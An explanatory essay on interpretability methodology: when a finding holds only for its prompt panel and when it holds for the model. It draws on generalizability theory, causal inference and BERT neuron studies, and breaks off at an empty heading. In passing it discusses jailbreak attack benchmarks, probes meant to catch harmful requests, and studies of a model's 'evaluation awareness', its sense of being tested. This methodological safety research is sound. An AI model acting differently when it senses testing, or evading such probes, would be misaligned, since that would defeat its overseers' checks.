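# Panel-relative findings and model-intrinsic claims in interpretability case studies

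## What it means for a finding to belong to a panel or to a model

Interpretability research tries to explain why a machine-learning model produces the outputs it does, often by examining the computation inside it. The models studied include language models, which are neural networks that take in text and assign a probability to each possible next piece of text, using a very large set of numbers (the weights) fixed by training. Much of the work consists of case studies, in which a researcher runs one model on a few dozen to several hundred thousand texts and uses the results to describe a behaviour or an internal component.

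A prompt is an input text given to a model, and the set of prompts behind a finding is its prompt panel. Even a large panel is a tiny part of what the model could receive. A finding may hold only for its panel, or it may hold for the model on nearly anything a user could type, and the wording of a published result often fits either reading.

### How a case study works

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) follows the usual steps in studying BERT, an early language model from Google. The researchers chose 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels. They ran every sentence through the model and recorded 768 numbers from its final layer. They then picked one of the 768 positions, sorted the sentences by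 the number at that position, and kept the ten highest from a given collection. To interpret the results, two annotators read each set of ten and noted any property the sentences shared, without knowing whether the ten were top scorers or a random draw.

For the neuron at position 221 in BERT, the top sentences from Quora were questions about what various songs mean. The other collections gave different patterns, so the Quora result alone doesn't show that BERT has a neuron for questions about songs.

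Behavioural case studies work the same way, but instead of internal numbers the researcher records outputs, such as whether the model refused, which option it picked, or how long it continued.

An activation is the number at one position inside the network while it processes a particular text. A direction is a line through the space of activations that a researcher takes to stand for a concept. A text's score on a direction is a weighted sum of its activations, and a single neuron is the special case in which only one activation has a nonzero weight. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of a text, such as whether it is harmful, from its activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) warns that a probe can be highly accurate even if the model doesn't use the information in its later computation. A circuit is a small part of the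 network whose components together carry out a computation that a person can follow. A cluster is a group of texts or responses that are close together by a stated measure of similarity.

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the field as moving from asking whether a network encodes a property, to whether a component causes a behaviour, to which algorithm connects the input to the behaviour. Answering a later question does not by itself widen a result's scope. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as their example in *Position*, a paper on causal reasoning in interpretability. If a researcher overwrites the activations at one layer and the model's refusals change, that is causal evidence that the edit changes refusal under the conditions tested, but it does not show that the edit would work on new jailbreaks, which are prompts written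 to get round a model's refusals.

### The two kinds of claim

Let M be a model with fixed weights and settings, P a panel of prompts, and T a measure, such as a refusal rate, the accuracy of a probe, or the share of a behaviour that remains when a researcher disables everything outside a circuit. The result of a case study is then T(M; P), the value of T for M on P.

A panel-relative finding names P. "T(M; P) = 0.5, where P is the hundred prompts in the appendix" is one. A model-intrinsic claim has more parts: a class C of panels, a value v, and a tolerance ε. It is the claim that

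|T(M; P) − v| ≤ ε for every P in C.

The same value v must apply to every panel P in the class C. If v could change with P, every finding would meet the condition, because v could be set to each panel's own result. Choosing the class takes as much care as choosing the tolerance. A panel of one prompt, answered once, gives a refusal rate of 0 or 1, so if C includes panels that small, no interesting claim about rates can meet the condition.

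A panel-relative finding, like a model-intrinsic claim, is about the model. If we keep the panel P fixed and replace M with a different model, the number will generally change, so T(M; P) for a named P is a fact about M. The mistake comes later, when someone repeats the result without mentioning P. "The model refused 50 of these 100 prompts" becomes "the model refuses half the time", which is neither true nor false until someone specifies the prompts.

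*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) states its findings relative to a panel of prompts. It presents a procedure for comparing two models, in which one component proposes a plain-English description of how their responses differ and another checks whether the description helps it tell the models apart on responses it has not seen. A description that passes is a real difference between the models, yet the paper still calls its findings "inherently conditioned on the prompt bank used to probe the models." Testing on new responses guards against a description that fits only the examples it came from, but not against a prompt bank that leaves out the kind of prompt on which the two models behave alike.

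There is some indirect evidence on how often authors state a panel-relative finding without mentioning the panel. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence supported. One common pattern they list is generalising a finding beyond the single input distribution it came from. But they scored claims by causal strength, so their figure does not estimate how often authors omit the panel. They attribute the problem more to unsettled terminology in a young field than to unreliable results.

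### A refusal rate that changes while the model does not

Suppose a model refuses 45 of 50 prompts about drug doses and 5 of 50 prompts about cooking. Its refusal rate on this equal mixture is 50%.

Now let w be the share of dose prompts in the mixture. With refusal rates of 0.9 on dose prompts and 0.1 on cooking prompts, the overall rate is

T = 0.9w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.1 + 0.8w.

| Share of dose prompts | Refusal rate |
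|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 100% | 90% |

The model is the same in every row. A pharmacy whose customers ask mostly about doses and a recipe site whose customers never do could both measure it honestly and publish 82% and 10%, respectively.

Comparisons between models also depend on the mix of prompts. Suppose a second model refuses 30% of prompts of either sort. It looks more permissive than the first on the equal mixture (30% against 50%) and stricter when one prompt in ten concerns doses (30% against 18%). The order flips where w is a quarter, so "the second model refuses less" is true only of panels where w is above a quarter.

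The first model's overall refusal rate supports only a narrow model-intrinsic claim. With a tolerance of five percentage points either way, the rate is stable only across mixtures whose dose share varies within a band 12.5 points wide. Reporting the two rates separately, 90% and 10%, is good practice because neither changes with the mixture, but each can still depend on the prompts within its group. Suppose the model refused all 25 dose prompts that asked about lethal quantities and 20 of the 25 that asked for the amount on the packet. The 90% is then an average of 100% and 80%, and it will change with the proportions of those two groups. One can keep dividing the groups until each holds a single prompt, but then there is no rate left to report. It is sensible to stop when the variation remaining within each group is small enough for the purpose at hand.

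The model refuses dose prompts more often than cooking prompts in every mixture in the table. But a result that varies with the panel in a known way is often more useful than a constant. The formula 0.1 + 0.8w, for example, holds for every mixture too, as long as the prompts within each topic stay the same, so a reader with a different mixture can use it to work out what to expect.

### Five widening scopes

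Between "these hundred prompts" and "the model" there are several stopping places, and a claim can stop at any of them:

1. This panel. The model refused 50 of these 100 prompts.
2. The distribution behind the panel. The model refuses about half of the prompts in some wider population, from which the researcher drew the hundred.
3. A stated class of distributions. The refusal rate stays within five points of 50% for every mixture of English dose and cooking questions in which doses make up between 44% and 56%.
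4. The whole model. The refusal rate is about 50% for any input the model can receive.
5. Other models. Models of the same family, or of the same size, or trained in the same way, also refuse about half.

An accurate record is enough to support a claim about the panel, but a claim about the distribution behind the panel requires that such a distribution exist. Often it doesn't. A researcher who writes a hundred prompts has not sampled them from anything, and would have to say what population they stand for before anyone could ask whether they represent it.

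Any figure for the whole model, rather than for one panel, depends on how prompts are weighted. A language model has a finite vocabulary and a limit on input length, so the set of possible prompts is finite, and in principle one could weight them all equally. The result would be worthless, because nearly all of them are random strings of word fragments. The weighting therefore has to come from outside the model, either from the people who use it or from the researcher's view of which prompts matter. Claims that a model can do something need no weighting. One prompt on which the model gives a lethal dose shows that it can do so, whatever the results on other panels. Claims that the model tends to do something, or never does it, are much harder to establish.

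Whether a finding holds in other models is a separate question, which Trott (2025) treats at length in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. He borrows a distinction from psychology between idiographic research, which describes an individual case, and nomothetic research, which seeks general laws. He argues that interpretability mostly has nomothetic aims but studies single model instances, each defined by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. Nobody knows what a representative sample of language models would be. He adds in a footnote that prompts could count as another axis of variation, which would make the reference population even harder to define.

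His own experiment concerns attention heads, components that determine which earlier words a model draws on when it processes the current one. He looked for previous-token heads, which attend to the immediately preceding token (a word or piece of a word), in the Pythia models, whose developers released copies saved during training. He examined nine training runs at each of four model sizes. The heads appeared at about the same point in all of them, after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, but their position in the network varied a good deal more. The claim that these models have previous-token heads that form early therefore generalizes from model to model, while a claim about which layer the head is in generalizes poorly.

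The texts in that experiment were ten English stories, so the claim covers a wide range of models but a fairly narrow range of prompts. The five scopes are therefore not quite cumulative, since a researcher can support a claim at the fifth without supporting one at the fourth. Trott checked that the heads behaved consistently from story to story, but they might behave differently on computer code or tables of figures.

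### Is anything intrinsic, if all behaviour depends on the input?

A sceptic will say that no claim about a model's behaviour can be model-intrinsic. A language model computes a function of its input, and any behaviour will change if the input changes enough. On this view, a claim about behaviour can only describe what the model does on particular prompts.

Psychologists and philosophers have had this argument about people. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) gives a short account of it. Situationists hold that character traits explain much less than we suppose, and they cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. Their critics either attack the experiments or revise the notion of a trait so that it allows for situations. Whole Trait Theory takes the latter course, treating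 a trait as a distribution of momentary states around a stable level. *Personas Are Not People* (2026), which draws on that theory, writes behaviour as

Y = τ + s(X) + ε,

a stable level τ, plus a response s to the situation X, plus noise ε. It also cites a study of Reddit posts in which 72 to 74% of the variance in personality measures lay within persons, with measurement noise included. Variation on that scale has not persuaded psychologists to give up talking about traits; *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) still describes them as average tendencies across situations.

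*EigenBench* (2025), which scores models by having them judge one another's answers, tested five models under five persona instructions (neutral, utilitarian, taoist, empathetic and corporate). The persona accounted for 79% of the variance in the scores and the underlying model for 21%. *EigenBench* interprets the 21% as evidence of dispositions that persist across prompts. It may be, but the figure is itself panel-relative because it depends on which personas the researchers chose. The model would presumably have accounted for much more of the variance with five paraphrases of the neutral instruction, and for less with five more extreme personas.

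The philosophy of dispositions offers a better reply to the sceptic. A disposition is a property that shows only under certain conditions. A glass is fragile, for example, even if nobody ever strikes it. Joshi and colleagues use the case of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same. A magnet brought near them reveals the difference but does not create it. Similarly, a model may be disposed to refuse questions about doses even while it is writing a recipe. Its behaviour depends on the input, but that is no objection, because the disposition is a pattern of dependence on input.

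The sceptic is right on a smaller point, that sentences omitting the condition can be unclear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) distinguishes canonical dispositions, which name their conditions and results ("disposed to break in response to being struck"), from conventional ones, which do not ("fragile"). Conventional terms are convenient and usually harmless because speakers fill the gap from context. Anyone who calls arsenic poisonous normally means poisonous to humans who swallow it. In "The model is cautious", "cautious" is a conventional term, but the context is missing. One reader imagines medical questions, another requests for malware, and each supplies a different P.

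Even when the condition is named, an object's behaviour can fail to match its disposition, as the encyclopedia's standard examples show. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material will not break when struck, yet most people would say that it is still fragile; philosophers call the packing a mask. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it will break when struck if someone who hates the sound of styrofoam stands ready to tear it up whenever anything strikes it. Philosophers call that person a mimicker. Both have counterparts in deployed language models. Developers often place standing instructions before the user's text, and an instruction to answer every medical question could mask a disposition to refuse them. A separate filter that replaces answers about drugs with an apology could mimic a disposition that the model lacks. In either case a researcher may measure the product's refusal rate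 perfectly and still be wrong about the model, so M in T(M; P) needs as definite a boundary as P does.

The philosophers Manley and Wasserman proposed that an object has the disposition to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of the cases in which something strikes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nobody knows how to weigh the cases. The refusal example has the same problem, since the same responses gave 50% under one weighting and 18% under another. Philosophy offers no neutral weighting, so the definition of a model-intrinsic claim requires a stated class of panels rather than a single average over all panels.

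The philosopher David Lewis calls dispositions intrinsic in the sense that two exact duplicates, under the same laws of nature, have the same ones. Two copies of a model's weights, run with the same settings, meet this standard even for a result on one odd panel. Other philosophers deny that all dispositions are intrinsic. In Sydney Shoemaker's example, a key can lose its power to open his front door if he changes the lock, though the key itself has not changed. The refusal rate that a company observes among its customers is similar, since it changes when the customers change. A model-intrinsic claim must meet a stricter standard than Lewis's, because the value must also stay the same when the panel changes.

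Whether a finding holds across panels has to be checked case by case. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, say that a personality profile that reflects a real trait recurs across items, framings and tasks. The profiles of the 56 models they tested largely did not. Broader claims have to hold across more panels. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) sets out a dispositionalist theory, on which believing or wanting something means having a suitable set of dispositions across a variety of actual and possible circumstances. On that theory, saying that a model wants something is a claim about a very wide class of panels, though the evidence probably comes from only one.

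### Other names for the distinction

Neither "panel-relative" nor "model-intrinsic" is a settled term in the literature, but several neighbouring fields have their own names for the idea. Psychologists distinguish states from traits. Experimental scientists use "external validity" for the extent to which a result holds outside the study that produced it, and measurement theorists call each choice that might change a score a "facet". In causal inference, an estimand is the exact quantity researchers are trying to measure, and transportability concerns when an effect found in one population carries over to another. Within interpretability, Bolukbasi and colleagues come closest when they distinguish dataset-level concepts, which hold only for texts like those in one dataset, from global ones. Joshi and colleagues already use "model-intrinsic" in a different sense, for structure that belongs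 to the model rather than coming from the interpreter's choice of how to represent the activations. A finding could be model-intrinsic in their sense and still hold on only one panel.

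## What sampling theory and causal theory allow one to infer

Experimental psychologists have also faced the problem of the panel. In 1973 Herbert Clark published a critique of how his colleagues analysed experiments on language and memory. A typical researcher would test a few dozen people on a few dozen words, show that the result was likely to hold for other people, and then write as though it also held for other words. The analysis had not allowed for a different choice of words. Clark called this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, because the researcher treats the words in the experiment as if they were all the words there are.

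### Words, wrappers and the fixed-effect fallacy

Suppose that people read nouns and verbs equally fast on average, but that reading times for individual words of either kind vary with a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds, since some words are long or rare. If a researcher picks 20 nouns and 20 verbs at random, the averages of the two lists will typically differ by about 13 milliseconds (40 × √(2/20)). Every participant reads the same lists, so this difference recurs across participants and may well be significant in a test that allows only for variation among people. Recruiting more participants only makes the estimate of the difference between these two lists more precise. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that nouns and verbs differ in general.

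In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments with linguistic materials. They found that tests which allow for variation only among people, or only among items, can in extreme cases give false positives at ten or more times the intended rate.

Statisticians would say that the researcher treated words as a fixed effect when they should have been a random one. A factor is fixed when the conclusion is only about the levels in the experiment, and random when those levels stand in for others that might have been used instead. A teacher who wants to know whether pupils can read the twenty nouns in next week's lesson should treat them as fixed, but a psychologist using the same nouns to test a theory about nouns in general should treat them as random. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, a statistics tutorial, explains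 that anyone who wants to make claims about all stimuli of a kind has to regard the ones presented as a random sample of those that could have been presented.

Psychologists still often neglect this. In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni argues that a verbal hypothesis and its statistical test must refer to roughly the same set of hypothetical observations, and that most tests in psychology fail this condition. Researchers routinely treat their subjects as random, but according to Yarkoni, few do the same for the stimuli, tasks or research sites that they clearly mean to generalise over. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* compares the standard analysis of brain imaging data with one that treats stimuli as random. The effects were much smaller in the second analysis despite fairly large samples of people, probably because there were few stimuli. Most researchers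 would object to comparing five highly variable people with five others, yet many make the same kind of comparison with pictures or words.

Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, acknowledge that Clark's critique changed how people analysed such experiments for the next two decades, but they also mention common misconceptions about it. Some designs are less exposed to the critique than the one with nouns and verbs. If the same words can appear in both conditions, for instance in large and small print, a long or rare word slows both conditions equally, so its effect cancels out when they are compared. Matching removes only the variation that the two conditions share, so if small print slows some words more than others, that difference remains.

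Interpretability researchers often match their prompts in this way by putting the same task text inside different wrappers, meaning framing text such as a line announcing an exam. Researchers have tried to measure "evaluation awareness", a model's internal sense that someone is testing it, by comparing its activations on prompts that announce an evaluation with its activations on prompts that look like ordinary use. Such a study may have four hundred task items but only one pair of wrappers, so its sample size is four hundred for tasks and one for wrappers. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) identifies the single wrapper as exactly Clark's case.

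More items cannot make up for missing wrappers. Suppose model A scores 60 and model B scores 40 under the wrapper "This is an exam", but A would score 40 and B 60 under "You are taking part in an assessment". A researcher who runs ten thousand items with only the exam wrapper will know the first two scores to within a fraction of a point but will have no information about the reversal.

### Generalizability theory

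A year before Clark's paper, Lee Cronbach and three colleagues published *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, which set out generalizability theory. They were concerned with people's test scores. A pupil's essay mark depends on the pupil, the essay topic and the marker, and the theory provides a way to estimate how much each contributes.

The object of measurement is the thing under study, here a model instead of a pupil. The facets are the choices that might change its score, here the wrapper and the set of items. The researcher also has to specify a universe of admissible observations, which *Dependability of preservice clinical teaching scores using Generalizability Theory* describes as all the observations a decision maker would accept as substitutes for the one collected. A generalizability study then estimates the variance due to each source, and a decision study uses those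 estimates to estimate how reliable a given design would be.

For models, wrappers and blocks of items, with every model seeing every wrapper and every block, one can write a single score as

score = overall mean + model + wrapper + item + (model × wrapper) + (model × item) + (wrapper × item) + residual.

The researcher wants to estimate the model term, which is the amount by which a model scores above or below the others on average over all admissible wrappers and items. The wrapper term covers wrappers that raise or lower every model's score by the same amount. Because all the models get the same wrappers and items, the wrapper, item and wrapper-by-item terms do not affect the ranking. The model-by-wrapper term covers wrappers that favour some models over others, and it produced the reversal of A and B.

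Averaging over k wrappers divides the variance of the model-by-wrapper term by k, and averaging over n item blocks divides the variance of the model-by-item term by n. The residual differs in every combination of wrapper and block, so its variance shrinks by kn. If V stands for variance, the generalizability coefficient is

V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × wrapper)/k + V(model × item)/n + V(residual)/(kn)].

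It runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the correlation one should expect between two sets of model scores if someone repeated the whole study with new wrappers and new items.

In an invented example, the variances are 1 for the model, 9 for model by wrapper, 1 for model by item and 9 for the residual. With one wrapper and one block, the coefficient is 1/(1 + 9 + 1 + 9), or 0.05.

| Wrappers (k) | Item blocks (n) | Coefficient |
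|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.10 |
| 25 | 4 | 0.59 |

Using ten times as many items raises the coefficient from 0.05 to 0.09, while using ten times as many wrappers raises it to 0.26. With one wrapper, the coefficient cannot exceed 0.10 however many items are used, because the model-by-wrapper variance stays at 9. The last three rows of the table all use a hundred combinations of wrapper and block per model, so the difference between 0.10 and 0.59 comes from how the researcher divides them between wrappers and blocks. Reaching the conventional standard of 0.80 would take at least 37 wrappers, even with a very large number of items.

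These results depend on the variances. If the model-by-item variance were 9 and the model-by-wrapper variance 1, the advice would be the opposite. In Noël's measurements on probes, as in the invented figures, the model-by-wrapper variance is far larger than the model-by-item variance.

The coefficient also depends on which facets the researcher treats as random, a point that *Modern applications of cross-classified random effects models in social and behavioral research* makes about generalizability coefficients in general. Suppose that in the second row of the table, with one wrapper and ten blocks, the researcher wants to draw conclusions only about that wrapper. The wrapper is then fixed, and a model's particular reaction to it is part of what is being measured rather than error. The 9 therefore joins the 1 in the numerator, and the coefficient becomes (1 + 9)/(1 + 9 + 0.1 + 0.9), which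 is 0.91. The same scores can thus give a ranking that is highly reliable for models under this wrapper but almost useless for models under wrappers generally. The ranking under this wrapper is a panel-relative finding, and it is legitimate as long as the claim names the wrapper.

A level, such as "model A scores 60", is harder to justify than a ranking. A wrapper that raises every model's score by ten points does not change the ranking, but it makes the 60 wrong for other wrappers. The coefficient for levels therefore adds the wrapper, item and wrapper-by-item variances to the denominator, so it can never be higher than the coefficient for rankings.

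### When a hundred prompts are worth twenty

Dividing by k and n assumes that each new wrapper or item block is an independent draw, but people who write prompts usually find a phrasing that produces an interesting result and then write others like it.

Suppose a panel of 100 prompts consists of 20 questions, each in five nearly identical wordings, and that a model always treats the five wordings alike. The panel then contains 20 independent observations. For a refusal rate of 50%, treating all 100 prompts as independent gives a standard error of 5 percentage points, but the correct value is about 11. If the wordings agree only partly, the correct standard error is between these values. Survey statisticians calculate the effective sample size as n/(1 + (b − 1)r), where n is the number of prompts, b is the number of prompts in each group and r is the correlation between responses within a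 group. With n = 100, b = 5 and r = 0.5, the effective sample size is about 33.

In a real benchmark, nobody has labelled the groups. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) tried to recover them from the text of the prompts. They turned the prompts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when texts have similar meanings, and measured how strongly the embeddings clustered. On a scale where 0.5 means randomly scattered and values near 1 mean tightly clustered, all fifteen benchmarks or parts of benchmarks scored above 0.6, and a set of world-history questions scored 0.90.

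Their correction is a Bayesian hierarchical model with a broad prior over the number of clusters. For each possible number, a standard algorithm sorts the prompts into that many clusters by the similarity of their embeddings. All prompts in a cluster share one success rate, which has a uniform prior from 0 to 1. The model then gives more weight to the numbers of clusters that better fit the observed successes and failures. The overall score is the unweighted average of the clusters' rates, so a cluster of thirty near-duplicates counts the same as a cluster of one.

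Llewellyn and colleagues tried this on four sets of attack prompts and two small language models, Mamba and Pythia, with 25 runs of each combination. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Clustering reduced their statistical model's prediction errors on held-out prompts by 4 to 73%. On one set of attacks, the usual average gave success rates of 31% against Mamba and 21% against Pythia. After the correction, the rates were 25 or 26% for Mamba, depending on the embedding, and 24% for Pythia, so most of the apparent difference came from how many variants of each attack the benchmark happened to contain. With human-labelled clusters, the order reversed, with rates of 20% for Mamba and 23% for Pythia.

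The correction gives each cluster equal weight, which is a choice about the target population. If the near-duplicates are there because attackers try that trick thirty times as often, the uncorrected average is the better estimate of what will happen in practice. The intervals around the corrected scores also still treat the clusters as a fixed effect, in Clark's terms, so they do not allow for the clusters that another benchmark would have contained. With human labels, the interval for Mamba on that set of attacks runs from 0.20 to 0.20, which is believable for those particular attacks but cannot be the uncertainty about attacks of that type in general.

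Wrappers, like items, are not independent when they share a part. Noël built 36 wrappers by pairing each of six ways of announcing an evaluation with each of six ways of suggesting ordinary use. Analysing them as 36 independent draws more than doubled the generalizability coefficient.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Even perfect sampling leaves open whether a model uses the information a probe picks up. A probe could predict refusal from the activations at one layer, under dozens of wrappers and on every topic anyone has thought of, without the model using that information. Joshi and colleagues approach such questions through computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which sorts claims by the kind of evidence they need.

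Association is the lowest rung. The researcher collects prompts that the model refused and prompts that it answered, and finds that the activations at some layer differ between them. This supports the claim that refusal is decodable from the layer, meaning that an outside observer could predict refusals from its activations. It doesn't support the claim that the layer computes refusal, or even that the model represents refusal there. An earlier layer might encode that a prompt mentions poison, and this might both change the later layer's activations and cause the refusal by a separate route. The earlier layer would then be a confounder, a common cause that makes the later layer's activations correlate with refusal even though neither causes the other.

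The next rung is intervention, where a researcher might, for example, overwrite the activations at the layer and count refusals. Because the researcher sets the activations, the confounder, the mention of poison, no longer affects them. If the refusal rate changes, the edit caused the change, at least under the conditions tested.

Some confounding can remain even when researchers edit the activations. Joshi and colleagues point out that an effect may reflect how the researcher made the edit, including the source of the replacement values and the strength of the edit. A direction added to the activations to produce refusals may represent several concepts at once. A successful edit also doesn't show that the edited layer is the only mechanism of refusal, since other parts of the network might produce refusals without it.

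The result of an intervention is also still an average over prompts. What the experiment establishes, in the notation of Joshi and colleagues, is that

E[p(y | do(h := h′), x)] ≠ E[p(y | x)],

where y is the response, h the activations, h′ the values that replace them, "do" marks the researcher's edit, and E is an average over prompts x from some distribution. Take the model that refuses 90% of questions about drug doses and 10% of questions about cooking, and suppose an edit brings refusals on dose questions down to 10% and leaves cooking alone. On an equal mixture the refusal rate falls by 40 points. Where one prompt in ten concerns doses, it falls by 8. A third researcher, whose edit raises refusals by 40 points on half the prompts and lowers them by 40 on the other half, will report no effect at all. The edit really does cause the change in every one of these cases, but the size of the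 change belongs to the panel as much as a plain refusal rate does.

The top rung, the counterfactual, concerns a single case. For example, after a jailbreak has got a harmful answer out of the model, one can ask what change to the activations would have made it refuse. The answer supports a claim about that one run of the model. Joshi and colleagues add that the claim does not extend to other inputs without a further theory of how the parts of the model depend on one another.

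They also hold that most "counterfactual" claims in interpretability are really claims about interventions. Their example is whether a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" would have output "Rome" if its fifth layer had held the activations produced by "The Colosseum is in". In Pearl's procedure, one first infers the background factors from the actual run, then makes the change and computes the result with those factors held fixed. Swapping the activations and rerunning the model performs only the middle step.

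Because a language model is a computer program, one can rerun it with the same weights, the same prompt and no randomness, changing only the activations in its fifth layer. For activations one can point to, this seems to answer the counterfactual exactly, since there are no hidden background factors to infer, although Joshi and colleagues list as an open question when swapping activations amounts to a true counterfactual. The difficulty is clearer for concepts. "Would the model have refused if it had thought the request dangerous?" has no definite answer until someone decides which activations count as thinking the request dangerous. Even when a rerun does settle a counterfactual, the result holds only for a panel of one prompt.

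### What the prompts leave undecided

Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state three things alongside a causal claim: the estimand, the intervention class and the equivalence class. The estimand is the quantity to be estimated, such as the average change in refusal rate over a named distribution of prompts. The intervention class is the set of manipulations the claim covers. Rewording the prompt, overwriting activations and editing the weights are different classes, and success with one does not guarantee success with another. The equivalence class is the set of hypotheses that the evidence cannot distinguish. A quantity is identifiable when it has the same value under every hypothesis in that class. Otherwise the data are compatible with more than one value, and collecting more data of the same kind will not determine which is correct.

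The choice of prompts strongly affects the size of the equivalence class. Suppose a researcher finds a direction on which honest answers score high and dishonest ones score low, and labels it "honesty". If the honest examples are also more formal, "formality" fits the evidence equally well. Joshi and colleagues argue that the label belongs to the direction together with the set of examples the researcher contrasted, not to the direction alone. A few dozen casual truths and formal lies would separate the two hypotheses, whereas a thousand more examples of formal honesty and casual dishonesty would not.

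As with Clark's lesson, variation of the right kind is what matters, but the remedies differ. A sampling theorist wants wrappers that represent the population, with rare combinations appearing rarely. To tell honesty from formality, one should deliberately include more of those rare combinations, so the panel no longer has the proportions of any real population. Getting both an identified cause and a representative average will usually require two sets of prompts, or a single set weighted afterwards to restore the true proportions.

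### Carrying an effect to another population

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed the theory of transportability for cases such as doctors in one city wanting to use the results of a medical trial from another. An effect is transportable when one can justify applying it to the new population, given what one knows about how the two populations differ.

In the simplest case, the populations differ only in the proportions of certain groups, and the effect within each group is the same in both. One can then reweight the effects by the new proportions, just as one can reweight a refusal rate. If a tenth of the questions on a site concern doses, this gives the fall of 8 points there for the edit that lowered refusals on dose questions by 80 points, without rerunning the experiment.

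The risk lies entirely in the assumption that effects within groups stay the same. Suppose users of the new site ask their dose questions through a fictional character, and the edit has no effect on such prompts. The forecast of 8 points will then be wrong, however carefully the original researcher measured the 80. One could correct it by splitting dose questions into plain and fictional ones, but only if the original panel contained some fictional ones, because a group with no members can't be reweighted.

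Interpretability research needs such methods but has made little use of them so far. Joshi and colleagues cite work showing that edits to a model's stored facts can revert when the question is paraphrased, and that directions that produce a behaviour on one type of prompt can fail on another. They regard these failures as the predictable result of unexamined assumptions about transport. "Predictable" slightly overstates the case, because they also list as an open question whether researchers can use the theory to determine, before making an edit, which prompts it will work on.

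### Who chooses the population

Neither sampling theory nor causal theory helps a researcher decide which prompts belong to the target population. The researcher has to supply the universe of admissible observations for sampling theory and the distribution of prompts for causal theory. Both also assume a kind of sampling that fits prompts badly. *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking*, which applies generalizability theory to creativity tests, treats its raters as a random sample from an infinite universe of interchangeable raters. This assumption is not literally true of raters, but it is tolerable. It is harder to say what the infinite universe of wrappers would be, and Noël accepts that his 36 wrappers are a designed set, so the amount of variance due to wrappers depends partly on his design.

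A hospital that wants to know how a model handles its pharmacists' questions can easily draw a random sample from last month's logs. Choosing what to sample is much harder for a claim about safety, because people who write jailbreaks look for whatever prompts the researcher left out, so their prompts have no fixed distribution to sample in advance.

Some researchers conclude that they don't need a general claim. In a 2025 essay, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues propose judging methods by their performance on a test task, chosen so that success would be real progress towards an ultimate goal. On this view, if a probe catches the harmful requests it is meant to catch, it matters little whether it has found "the" representation of harm. Joshi and colleagues grant that there is remarkable evidence of usefulness without any proof of identification. For instance,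 chess grandmasters have improved by studying concepts extracted from a chess-playing network.

Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a test task is informative about anything else only if it rules out explanations that would do well on the test and badly on the real goal. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. These probes failed when the kind of text changed. In their view, the training texts had not determined which features should carry over, and a researcher who had asked about identification could have predicted the failure.

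Whether the pragmatic view is enough depends on how the probe is used. The hospital can keep sampling its own logs every month, and if the probe keeps catching what it should, the hospital has a well-supported claim about its own prompts and needs no other. A developer who tests a probe on last year's jailbreaks and relies on it against next year's needs more, because that is a claim about prompts nobody has tested, even if it doesn't use the word "mechanism".

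The alternative that Joshi and colleagues offer is largely untried. An identification result holds only under its assumptions, and they acknowledge that one must ask whether those assumptions still hold once the model is in use. The failures they cite show that unidentified features can break when the texts change, but they don't show that identified features would survive. Joshi and colleagues allow that extensive testing on varied inputs can partly establish reliability in deployment, and they leave it to future work to check whether their framework can predict failures.

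## Experiments on neurons and probes with the texts changed

Researchers can test whether a result is specific to its panel by keeping the model and method fixed and changing only the texts. When they did this for single neurons and for probes, the results changed with the texts. Another group found traces of a model's training even on texts unrelated to that training.

### One neuron, several apparent meanings

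The BERT study dates from 2021 and used a model from 2018, but researchers still interpret neurons by reading the texts that activate them most strongly. For neuron 221, the Quora questions about songs were only one of several patterns. The top question-answering passages from Wikipedia began with dates, including one about talks on 16 June 2006 over a new stadium for Everton and another about an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In the top passages from novels, characters took things out of a coat, a pocket or a briefcase. A researcher with only one of these collections would have found a clear pattern and misdescribed the neuron.

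Bolukbasi and colleagues picked 25 neurons at random and found that this was typical. Across the four collections, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average, where a neuron with a single meaning would have one. The annotators were not simply imagining the patterns, since both saw one in 80% of the sets of top sentences but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences. They disagreed about 8% of the top-sentence sets and 38% of the random ones.

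The researchers also tried 33 directions with random weights. Although there is little reason to expect such directions to represent anything, both annotators saw a pattern in 82% of the sets of top sentences for these directions. A typical pattern covered 6.9 of the ten sentences for a random direction and 6.8 for a neuron, compared with 5.1 for randomly chosen sentences. A clear pattern in the top ten is therefore poor evidence that a neuron has its own meaning, since random directions usually produce one too.

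### Local, dataset-level and global concepts

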